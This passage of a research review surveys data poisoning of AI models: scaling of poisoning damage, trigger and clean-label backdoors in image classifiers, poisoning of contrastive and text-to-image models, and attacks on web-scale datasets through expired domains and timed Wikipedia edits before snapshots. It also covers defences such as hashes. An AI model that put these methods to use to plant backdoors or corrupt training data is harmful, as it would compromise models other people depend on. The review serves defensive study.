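which is lowest at θ = εd. Huber's formula gives the same shift for an average. The clean loss, which was zero at its minimum, is now ε²d². The poison moves the parameter in proportion to ε, but the curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift costs only the square of its size. Doubling the poisoning rate quadruples the damage, and a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage.

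Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of parameters. If the clean and poisoned losses are analytic functions of the parameters (a strong form of smoothness), and the clean model is at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, then the damage is generally proportional to ε² when ε is small. Under these conditions, the leading power of ε must be a whole number.

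In their experiments it was not. The measurements approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where the exponent a was not a whole number and depended on both model size and training time. Early in training, the exponent was near 1 in both smaller and larger models. It then fell in the smaller ones, while in the larger ones it rose towards a fractional value above 1. At a training length chosen for each size by an older scaling rule, both the exponent a and the constant C increased with model size.

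Those two increases have opposite effects on how well a large model withstands poison. For example, if a hypothetical small model had C = 1 and a = 1 and a large one had C = 4 and a = 1.5, a poisoning rate of 1% would raise perplexity by 1% in the small model and 0.4% in the large one. A rate of 20% would raise it by 20% in the small model and about 36% in the large one. Whether larger models are more sensitive to poison can therefore depend on the poisoning rate.

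The trend with model size may also partly reflect training length. Halder and colleagues list a training budget of 39.9 billion tokens for their largest model, about twice what their formula gives for that size.

An exponent between 1 and 2 could come from a sum of linear and quadratic damage rather than a new kind of law. Over a narrow range of poisoning rates, Aε + Bε² looks much like a power law with such an exponent. A linear term is likely for at least two reasons. A model whose training stopped early is not at a minimum, so a small shift can change its loss in proportion to ε. Also, when two models train on the same number of tokens, the poisoned one sees slightly less clean text. Halder and colleagues accept that early stopping adds a linear term, but argue that it does not explain the fractional exponents in their stronger models.

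### Rare data as an explanation

Their proposed explanation starts from the same trade-off as outlier removal. Suppose that a learner clips every value above a limit τ. A low limit restrains the poison but also discards information from genuine extreme values. With heavy-tailed data, in which very large values are rare but still matter, that loss shrinks only slowly as the limit rises. If the error from clipping clean data falls as τ^(−β), the pull of the poison grows as ετ^γ, and the learner sets τ where the two balance, then the damage is proportional to ε^a with

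a = 2β / (β + γ).

When β and γ are equal, the exponent is 1. As the tail of the clean data gets thinner, β grows and the exponent approaches 2.

Halder and colleagues proved this relation and then worked out every step for a simplified regression model, in which the chance of a value above t is t^(−q). The exponent there depends on how much clean data is available for each parameter:

- With a fixed ratio of parameters to examples, the damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). Each parameter depends on only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned one can badly distort it. Lowering ε means that fewer parameters are hit, but does not make each hit any milder.
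- With far more examples than parameters, the damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). Every parameter receives some poison, but plenty of clean data dilutes it.

For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Ignoring constants, a 1% poisoning rate would cause damage of 0.1 where clean data is scarce and 0.01 where it is plentiful. The paper's simulations of the regression model matched both exponents.

The link to real language models relies on assumptions. Halder and colleagues treat the loss near a late stage of training as a quadratic function. Training corrects the parameters quickly in directions where this function curves steeply and slowly where it is almost flat. Stopping after a finite time leaves the flat directions only partly learned, which works like clipping, with training time acting as the limit τ. A fractional exponent follows if enough directions are nearly flat and training stops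 roughly when the remaining error on clean data balances the influence of the poison. For the first condition, the researchers have measurements from one model with 168 million parameters, trained on up to 3 billion tokens, and they mark parts of the measured range as numerically unreliable. They assume the second condition. They describe this mechanism as plausible but not established.

They also expect the measured power law to break down at very low poisoning rates, where a poisoned example may affect parts of the model trained on little clean data. If language models behave like the regression model with q = 2, damage at those rates would shrink more slowly than the fitted curve predicts. The curve is therefore a poor guide to general damage at the far lower rates that are enough to plant a backdoor.

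## How few samples can control an image model?

An attacker who only wants to control the output for one photograph, or for pictures that contain a particular sticker, does not have to outweigh the clean data, because few or no clean examples resemble those inputs. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imagine a security system that classifies photographs of luggage. If an attacker could add a photograph of their own suitcase to the training data with the label "safe", the network could memorise it without losing what it had learned from other suitcases, because deep networks can fit almost any set of labels.

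That attacker would have to control both the picture and its label. Much of the research since 2017 is about how close an attacker can come to the same result with less control.

### Trigger patches with wrong labels

*BadNets* (2017) studied an attack in which a company trains a network for a customer and plants a backdoor in it. To poison a classifier of handwritten digits, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg copied some of the training images and added a trigger, either a bright pixel or a small bright pattern, to the corner of each copy. They labelled the copied 0s as 1s, the 1s as 2s and so on. The network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of test digits that had the trigger. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poison. Some filters in the network's first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger.

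They also poisoned a traffic-sign detector trained on a dataset of 8,612 images. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the detector classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker's design. When the researchers put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

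The digit attack still worked when poisoned copies made up 10% of the training set, or thousands of images. This result is weak evidence of how many images an outsider would need, because the attacker in Gu and colleagues' study ran the training. The researchers also sometimes had to change the training settings before the network would fit the poisoned data.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned images, although their attacker knew neither the network nor its training data. They trained a face-recognition network from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Every poisoned image was labelled with the name of the person the attacker wanted to impersonate.

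| What the poisoned images showed | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person's photograph, with slight random noise | 5 | 100% |
| Various faces with purple sunglasses pasted on | 57 | about 90% |
| Various faces with a random pattern blended in at 20% strength | 115 | 97% |
| Various faces with a cartoon blended in at 2% strength | 115 | 83% |
| Various faces with large black-framed glasses at 20% strength | 57 | 7% |

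Accuracy on clean faces stayed above 97% in all these tests. The researchers made the three blended triggers stronger at test time than in the training images.

Five images were enough when the network only had to recognise noisy versions of one photograph. The other triggers had to work on any face, so the network needed to learn to ignore the face and respond to the pattern. The black-framed glasses probably did badly because they cover less of the face than the sunglasses. With 577 poisoned images, every glasses trigger that Chen and colleagues blended in this way worked more than 90% of the time.

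The 57 poisoned images made up about 0.01% of the dataset, but all were labelled with the same person's name. The average person in the dataset had roughly 470 images, so the poison would have made up about a ninth of the images under that person's name. For someone with only 100 images, it would have been more than a third. The training procedure drew 90 images of each person in every pass through the data, so the poison's share of the images under that name determined how often it appeared in training.

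Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends wearing real glasses. With 40 poisoned images, half of them real photographs of the other four friends, two of the five could fool the network from every angle while wearing sunglasses. The attack was less reliable for the other three, even with 200 poisoned images.

### Feature collision with correct labels

A person who checked the face dataset by hand might notice that dozens of different people had the same name. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack that would survive such a check. Suppose that the attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and alters it slightly, so that it still looks like a dog to a person but the network represents it internally almost as it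 represents the fish. The altered image x minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the fish, b is the original dog photograph and f(x) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer. The first term brings the two internal representations together, while the second keeps the pixels close to those of the original photograph. A larger β gives a less visible change.

A human labeller then correctly labels the altered image as a dog. When the developer trains a new last layer on this data, the boundary between the classes shifts so that the altered dog falls on the dog side. The fish lies so close to the altered dog that it usually ends up on that side too.

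Shafahi and colleagues tested this on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish, plus a single poisoned image. They repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack worked every time. Accuracy on the other test images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The layer they trained had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could classify every training image correctly, including the poisoned one. This is the simplest case of the argument about memorisation, which is weaker when a developer has many more examples than weights.

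A single poisoned image failed when the developer retrained the whole network. The attacker had altered an image of a frog so that the network's internal representation of it resembled that of an aeroplane. Retraining adjusted the early layers until the network represented the altered frog as a frog again, while still grouping the aeroplane with other aeroplanes. A flexible network can fit a poisoned sample without making the mistake the attacker intended.

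To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned images made from 50 different photographs, each with a faint copy of the target laid over it. No small adjustment to the early layers could then separate all of them from the target. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a network already trained on clean data, the attack made the network classify a target bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It made the network classify a target aeroplane as a frog 53% of the time with random targets, and 70% of the time with the aeroplanes the network had classified with the least confidence. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the method almost never worked on networks trained from scratch.

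### Matching gradients

Biggio and colleagues could retrain their small SVM after every change to the poison, but doing the same with a deep network would take too much computing. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated the result of retraining by simulating a few training steps at a time and was the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues estimated that using it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 classes, would take over 500 days on one graphics processor, while their own method took less than four hours.

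It works on the gradients that training follows when it adjusts the parameters θ. If the suitcase photograph were in the training data with the label "safe", it would contribute the gradient

g_target = ∇_θ L(F(x_t, θ), y_adv),

where F is the network, L is the loss, x_t is the target image and y_adv is the label the attacker wants. The attacker can't insert that example, but can alter P correctly labelled images so that together they push the parameters the same way. Their combined gradient is

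g_poison = Σ ∇_θ L(F(x_i + Δ_i, θ), y_i),

where Δ_i is the small change to image i and y_i is its correct label. The attacker searches for changes that minimise

1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ × ‖g_poison‖).

This equals 0 when the gradients point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary so much during training that the attacker could not match them throughout. When the gradients align well, every step that helps the network fit the poisoned images also brings it closer to misclassifying the target.

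Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss on the attacker's chosen label falls at each step as long as the training gradient stays aligned with g_target and the steps are small enough. They could not guarantee this alignment, because the attacker computes it for one clean, already trained network, while the victim's network starts from different random parameters. In their measurements, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data and was negative on clean data.

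On CIFAR-10, poisoning 500 of 50,000 images made the attack succeed 90% of the time, measured on ten random targets with eight newly trained networks each. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. In a separate test, randomly cropping and flipping the training images cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but it recovered to 91% when the attacker allowed for these operations while making the poison. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images with changes of at most 8 out of 255 gave an 80% success rate.

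ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so poisoning 0.05% of them means altering about 640. That is similar to the number altered on CIFAR-10, although the percentage is one-twentieth as large. All the poisoned images belong to the class that the attacker wants the network to output. An ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 images, so the attacker had to alter roughly half of the class or more, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. An outsider would find that much harder than a reader might expect from the 0.05% figure.

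Both results also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains networks of undisclosed design. They poisoned 0.1% of the dataset and made the changes more visible. The attacker's label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in every run.

### Models trained on images and captions

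Attackers need less subtlety when nobody checks the labels. Contrastive models learn from images and the captions that appeared with them on the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns an image a into a list of numbers f(a) and another that turns a caption b into a list g(b) of the same length. The similarity of image i and caption j is

s_ij = f(a_i) · g(b_j).

For a batch of N pairs, training gives image i the loss

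L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

where the sum covers all N captions in the batch and τ is a scaling factor. The loss is small when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. In a batch of four, if s/τ is 2 for the right caption and 0 for the other three, the model gives the right caption a probability of e²/(e² + 3), or about 71%, and the loss is 0.34. If s/τ rises to 4, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. CLIP's training also adds the same loss in the other direction, from each caption to the images.

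A trained model can classify pictures without further training. A user writes captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model chooses the caption most similar to the picture.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked contrastive models by adding pictures with false captions to the training data. For a targeted attack, they paired one picture with several captions about the target class, such as basketball. With only one caption, the model could reduce its loss by changing only how it represents the caption. With several different captions, it is simpler for the model to change how it represents the picture they share.

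Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack used three poisoned image-caption pairs in the 3-million-pair Conceptual Captions dataset (0.0001%). In 40% of trials, the model assigned the target image to the attacker's chosen class out of 1,000. In a 15-million-pair subset of the YFCC dataset, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. They measured success as a fraction of 32 trained models, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two datasets.

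To create a backdoor, the researchers put a small checkerboard patch on many different pictures and gave them all captions about one class. Poisoning 300 of the 3 million image-caption pairs, or 0.01%, made the backdoor work 50% of the time. As with the face-recognition attacks, controlling the model's output on one known picture took far fewer samples than making a trigger work on any picture.

Carlini and Terzis then varied the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. To save computing time, they measured how similarly the model represented different pictures with the patch added, which closely predicts whether it will classify them alike. With 300 poisoned pairs, this similarity hardly changed between 50,000 and 3 million training pairs, although the poisoning rate fell sixtyfold. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was just as strong up to a million training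 pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. The number of poisoned pairs therefore predicted success better than the percentage did, up to a dataset size that depended on that number. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, but it worked in some runs at 5 million and consistently at 30 million.

These models and datasets are small by current standards, but Carlini and colleagues later tested an attack on a much larger dataset, LAION-400M, by replacing 1,000 of its images. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks on contrastive models in several other settings, including graph data and federated learning.

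Recent attacks also target chatbots that accept pictures. BadVision, a 2025 attack in Li and colleagues' survey, poisons only the image-processing component, so that it represents any picture with a trigger as if it were a different picture chosen by the attacker. The chatbot then describes the wrong content. Shadowcast (2024), from the same survey, needs no trigger. It makes the model represent pictures of one concept like those of another, so that the chatbot writes about the second when a user shows it the first. Carlini and Terzis's counts can't be applied directly to these systems, which differ in size, training data and number of training stages.

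### Changing what a model draws

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attacks models that generate pictures from text. The attacker wants the model to draw a cat whenever a user asks for a dog. Because the attack uses no trigger and clean pictures of dogs in the training data work against it, the model can't just memorise an exception. The poisoned samples have to outweigh the clean data about dogs, but not the rest of the training data.

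A single concept often appears in only a small part of an image model's training data, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. They counted how often nouns appeared in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. "Dragon" appeared in 0.049% of the captions and "anime" in 0.027%.

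A crude version of the attack adds mislabelled pairs to the training data, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs. The 121 concepts they attacked had an average of 2,260 related clean samples each. People judged the attack successful 82% of the time with 500 mislabelled pairs and 98% of the time with 1,000.

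Nightshade needs fewer samples and hides the mismatch between picture and caption. The attacker uses a publicly available model to generate typical pictures of a cat, then makes small changes to real photographs of dogs until the model's image network represents them like those cats. The method resembles feature collision. The altered photographs still look like dogs to a person and have captions about dogs, but a model trained on them learns to connect the word "dog" with a cat's features. Clean samples vary in composition, background and caption wording, so they push the model's parameters in partly conflicting directions. The poisoned samples are all about one concept and push the parameters the same way, so each has more influence.

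The researchers measured success by generating 1,000 pictures per concept and using a CLIP classifier to check whether each picture showed the intended concept. They also asked 185 people to rate samples. With 50 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84%. Clean models failed the classifier's check less than 8% of the time. Even when a poisoned model drew the right object, it was often malformed, such as a dog with six legs.

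The number of poisoned samples needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the number of clean samples related to the concept, averaging about 2% of them. Those related samples are a small part of the dataset. If the same ratio held for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, attacking a concept with 240,000 related images would take about 4,800 poisoned ones, but Shan and colleagues did not train a model from scratch at that scale.

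The results on widely used models, including Stable Diffusion XL, come from an easier setting for the attacker. These models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean samples per concept, and the researchers updated them on only 100,000 new pairs. If dogs appear in 0.1% of captions, as in LAION-Aesthetic, the new pairs would include only about 100 dogs, so 100 poisoned samples would make up half of the dog samples in the update. The low counts therefore apply to a developer who updates an existing model on a small batch of new data. In the main tests, the attacker also had the clean version of the model under attack.

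The damage spread to related concepts, so poisoning "fantasy art" also affected pictures of dragons. When the researchers attacked 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL at once, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. At 100 samples per concept, this attack would take 25,000 poisoned images, a large share of the data in an update of this size.

Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a way for artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission, and reported that it resists a range of defences. Later researchers have worked on detecting and removing alterations like those Nightshade makes to images. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied LightShed to images treated with Nightshade and with Glaze, an earlier tool that protects artists' styles from imitation. LightShed estimates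 the hidden alteration, subtracts it and scores how likely the image is to have been altered. A developer with an accurate detector of this kind could discard poisoned images or clean them before training.

Glaze has performed poorly in testing. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested version 2.0 on one cartoon artist's work. It altered the images more visibly than the previous version but gave no better protection against imitators who processed the images before training on them. This is only indirect evidence about Nightshade, because Glaze is meant to stop someone from fine-tuning a model on a few of an artist's pictures, most of them protected. But both tools rely on small pixel changes that alter how a model represents a picture, so processing that removes those changes could weaken either one. The counts of 50 to 200 images come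 from tests in which the developer trained on Nightshade's images without cleaning them first.

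## Can an outsider alter a web-scale dataset?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poisoned samples into the training data themselves. Most poisoning researchers assume that an attacker could do the same, and ask how much harm the poison does, whether anyone would notice it, how to defend against it or how to defeat the defence. Hundreds of papers had already covered those questions when Carlini and colleagues asked how an attacker would get poison into a real dataset. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and suggest this may be partly because earlier research had ignored this step.

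An attacker can publish poisoned pages and hope that a crawler collects them. Carlini and colleagues looked instead for ways to change content that was certain to end up in a dataset. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes the content at a web address after a dataset's maintainer has listed the address but before users download from it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator soon removes it from the live page.

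Both attacks assume an attacker with little money, modest skills and no inside help. The attacker knows which web addresses the dataset uses but can't add to them or change the captions. The attacks also assume that everyone who maintains or downloads the dataset is honest.

### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of links. The images for LAION-5B's five billion entries would fill several hundred terabytes, and privacy and copyright concerns also discourage maintainers from hosting copies. LAION's *Questions, answered* page states that the organisation's datasets contain only links and metadata such as captions, so anyone who wants an image taken off the web has to contact the website that hosts it.

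The maintainer of such a list sees each image at the time of collection, but a user who downloads the dataset two years later gets whatever each address serves by then. If the holder of a domain stops renewing its registration, anyone can register the name and serve any content from the old addresses. Criminals have already used this method for other purposes, for example by taking over domains that had belonged to defunct banks or that hosted code other websites still loaded. The new owner of a domain in an image dataset does not need to know when people will download the images, because every later download gets the new content.

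To measure how much of each dataset was exposed, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in it from two data centres in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups reported that it did not exist, and as buyable if at least one registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains held by squatters, who buy domains to resell them, because those are often expensive and slow to acquire. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of the dataset $1,000 would buy.

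The first version of the paper covered ten datasets, and the 2024 revision added three released later. The table shows nine of the 13. The share of each dataset that an attacker could buy for $1,000 is a minimum, and the last column converts it into a number of images.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
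| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
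| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of their images on expired domains because their links have had longer to lapse. They are also much smaller, so a larger share can still mean fewer images. PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs, had by far the largest share on expired domains, but $1,000 would have bought control of only about 190 of its images.

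Some of a dataset's exposure exists on the day it is released. The maintainers of COYO-700M published it on 30 August 2022, and that same day Carlini and colleagues found that 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that they could have bought for less than $1,000. The maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01% of each dataset would cost less than $60 a year at July 2023 prices, although in the caption of their price chart they write only that it "often" costs that little. For LAION-400M, this is about 0.15 cents per image. The cost is low because the attacker buys the domains that host the most images per dollar, regardless of how those images are captioned.

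### Counting downloads and looking for past attacks

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. Some of these datasets were years old, and most researchers who wanted one might already have had a copy. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded the requests that arrived over a year from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so the purchase added nothing to anyone's training data.

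The server received about 15 million requests a month, including many from crawlers and ordinary visitors. The researchers counted an internet address as having downloaded a dataset only if it met two conditions:

- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the researchers' domains, including at least one from each of the six.
- At least half of its requests to the researchers' domains were for images in that dataset.

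For CC3M, the Conceptual Captions dataset of about 3 million pairs, the two conditions together cut the number of addresses from 2,401 to 64. The order of the requests supports this way of counting. Conceptual 12M lists its images in random order, and most of the addresses that passed the test requested them in exactly that order, which would be unlikely unless they were working through the list.

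Carlini and colleagues report that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number may be higher, since they would not have counted a download spread over several internet addresses. In a talk about the study, the researchers pointed out that anyone who had downloaded one of these datasets in the previous six months had trusted them not to poison it.

CC3M had at least 29 downloads a month, LAION-400M at least 10, and LAION-2B-en only 7. People rarely downloaded the billion-image datasets whole and more often used smaller subsets, such as LAION-Aesthetics. A poisoned link in a large dataset can therefore also affect people who never use that dataset directly.

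Anyone could have carried out this attack for years, so the researchers looked for signs that somebody had. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC3M, for which they had the original files, only one domain hosting more than ten images met both conditions. It belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more domains, but their registrations had only lapsed temporarily and the original owners still had them.

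The search of LAION-400M was less thorough. Nobody had saved the original files, so the researchers checked for changes using the numerical representations that a CLIP model had produced from them. By this measure, 183 million of the 408 million images had changed by August 2022, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. None looked malicious, but a sample of that size could easily have missed a small attack.

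### Testing the attack on LAION-400M

Buying a domain gives no control over the captions, so Carlini and colleagues selected images that already had suitable ones. For example, to make a model classify an unrelated picture as an apple, they found 1,000 images on buyable domains with captions containing the word "apple" and replaced each image with that picture.

The researchers made these changes only in their own copy of the dataset. They chose ten ImageNet classes and a picture for each, and limited the total cost of the domains for all ten to $1,000. They also chose ten harmless pictures and tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion 1.4 flag them as unsafe. The filter compares a picture's CLIP representation with those of a list of forbidden concepts. They put each harmless picture into 1,000 entries that LAION's metadata labelled as unsafe.

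Training on 400 million images is expensive, so the researchers trained a single CLIP model on data containing all 20 attacks. The attacks succeeded for 60% of the pictures meant to change class and 90% of those meant to trigger the safety filter (the paper's main text gives the second figure as "above 90%"). Each attack replaced 0.00025% of the dataset, one-fortieth of the 0.01% that $60 could buy. An attack may still cost more than one-fortieth of $60, because it needs particular captions and the cheapest domains may not have them.

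The percentages are rough because they come from ten pictures each and one trained model. Carlini and colleagues report no runs with fewer than 1,000 images per attack, so their results do not show how few would have been enough. Both attacks targeted one known picture at a time. They did not test a backdoor, which needed far more poisoned pairs than a targeted attack in Carlini and Terzis's earlier experiments.

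The result also depends on what a developer does with the images after downloading them. *DataComp* (2023), a study of how to filter image-caption datasets, explains that LAION kept only pairs whose image and caption were similar enough according to a CLIP model's score. LAION ran this check when it built the list, before any attacker would have swapped the images. A developer who repeated it after the download would probably discard many pictures unrelated to their captions. The attack on the safety filter would fail against a developer who first removed every entry labelled as unsafe. Carlini and colleagues describe neither step in their simulation.

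### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

An attacker can't buy Wikipedia's domain, and its editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids automated copying of the live site and offers regular snapshots instead. The English edition's snapshots start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Wikipedia supplied more than three-quarters of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, though it makes up a much smaller share of later training datasets.

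A snapshot of English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, so an attacker has to predict when it will reach a particular article. Several programs run in parallel, and each copies its own block of articles in the order of their ID numbers. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the time at which each snapshot starts. The programs work at almost the same speed every time, which gives the prediction

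t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev),

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, t₀,prev is the start of the previous one and t_prev is the time when the previous one reached the article. If the previous snapshot reached it nine hours after starting, the next will probably take about nine hours too.

Wikipedia doesn't publish t_prev, but it can be estimated from edit histories. A snapshot includes every edit made to an article before t_prev and none made after, so t_prev lies between the last edit included and the first one missing. Those two edits may be days apart, but the program copies the articles in a block in order, so the edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. Carlini and colleagues combined these limits to estimate t_prev with a maximum error of 27 minutes on average. Their predictions for the next snapshot mostly fell within about 30 minutes of the estimates they made afterwards.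 They tended to predict too late a time, because the copying speeds up slightly from one snapshot to the next.

They also needed to know how long a malicious edit would last. They considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia to find out, so they studied other people's edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They looked for comments that editors commonly use when undoing a change, and assumed that each one referred to the edit immediately before. Editors undid about half of these earlier edits within five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour.

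A malicious edit can miss the snapshot for two reasons. If the attacker makes it too late, the program has already copied the article. If the attacker makes it too early, an editor may undo it before the program arrives. For an edit made at a chosen time before or after the predicted one, the expected success rate is the average over all articles of

An outsider's edit to an article can enter the dataset only if it is made before the program copies that article. In that case, the chance that the copy includes the edit is one minus the chance that an editor has already undone it.

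The researchers knew only the interval in which the program had copied each article. They used the end of the interval for the first factor and the beginning for the second, so both choices lowered the estimate of the attacker's success. They estimated that an attacker who made one edit to every article in English Wikipedia, with the best choice of timing, would get 6.5% of the edits into the snapshot. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into the snapshot would take about 3,800 edits.

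Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could poison such a large share of Wikipedia, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' IP addresses. Their estimate also uses the best timing, chosen with hindsight. However, it allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a few articles could make several. It also assumes that editors would treat this attack like ordinary vandalism. They might react faster to thousands of bad edits in one day, and more slowly to a small, plausible false statement.

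The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. Their estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so their timing is easier to predict. A low estimate does not always mean an edition is safe. People edit the Slovak and Slovenian editions less often, for example, so the copying time can only be narrowed to wide intervals from the edit history, and the researchers' cautious method then gives a very low estimate. Multilingual training datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

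### Checking images against hashes

Carlini and colleagues' defence against split-view poisoning uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash, and with a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the maintainer publishes each image's hash next to its address, a download program can hash each file it receives and discard any that do not match. An attacker who buys the domain then has no known practical way to serve a poisoned image that passes the check.

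Hashes protect only against changes made after they are calculated. If an attacker swapped an image before then, the poisoned version will match the published hash. This matters for LAION-400M, whose original files no longer exist, so any new hashes would have to come from a later download. The check also relies on an honest maintainer, since anyone who controls the list can change the hashes too. As a longer-term remedy, Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, so that users could tell if a maintainer gave different people different versions of a dataset.

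The larger problem is that websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would have discarded 1.8 million images, 62% of those still available, even though the search for past attacks on CC3M had found none.

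A perceptual hash gives similar-looking pictures the same or nearly the same code, so a check that uses one would accept a resized copy. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, but they give little protection against a deliberate attack, because researchers have shown that an attacker can alter a different picture until its hash matches the original's.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw in an established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks. They compared the attack to SQL injection, which still works on unprotected databases although programmers have known for years how to prevent it. They also reported that LAION-400M's maintainers had made hashes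 optional because many users preferred an accurate model to a secure one. Given the CC3M figures, that preference is understandable, and many developers will probably leave the check switched off.

### Changing how snapshots work

Hashes cannot prevent frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot when its publisher calculates the hash. They can only confirm that a user has received the same file as everyone else. In *File checksums*, a user called jwkirchenbauer asked for hashes of a text dataset on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models. A staff member replied that the site already names each stored file by its SHA-256 hash. This makes corrupted downloads easy to detect.

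Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences that would require an attacker's edit to survive longer before it could enter a snapshot. In the first, Wikipedia would copy its articles in random order. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to undo a bad edit. If the copying took 24 hours and could reach an article at any time, a bad edit would have about a 2.5/24 chance, or just over 10%, of being live when the article was copied. The researchers therefore estimate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles, provided the attacker did not use other accounts to restore the edit.

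The remaining 10% or so is higher than the 6.5% estimated for the existing system, but the 6.5% is deliberately low, so the two figures are not comparable. A better comparison is the researchers' simpler calculation, which estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the snapshot on average. Of the edits that are undone, 32% last longer than that. Compared with that 32%, random order would prevent about two-thirds of the attacks that now succeed.

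In the second proposal, Wikipedia would hold the snapshot of each article for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share of bad edits left in the snapshot would fall from about half to a tenth. Only trusted moderators' changes would be applied, because an attacker might otherwise use the waiting period to tamper with the article again.

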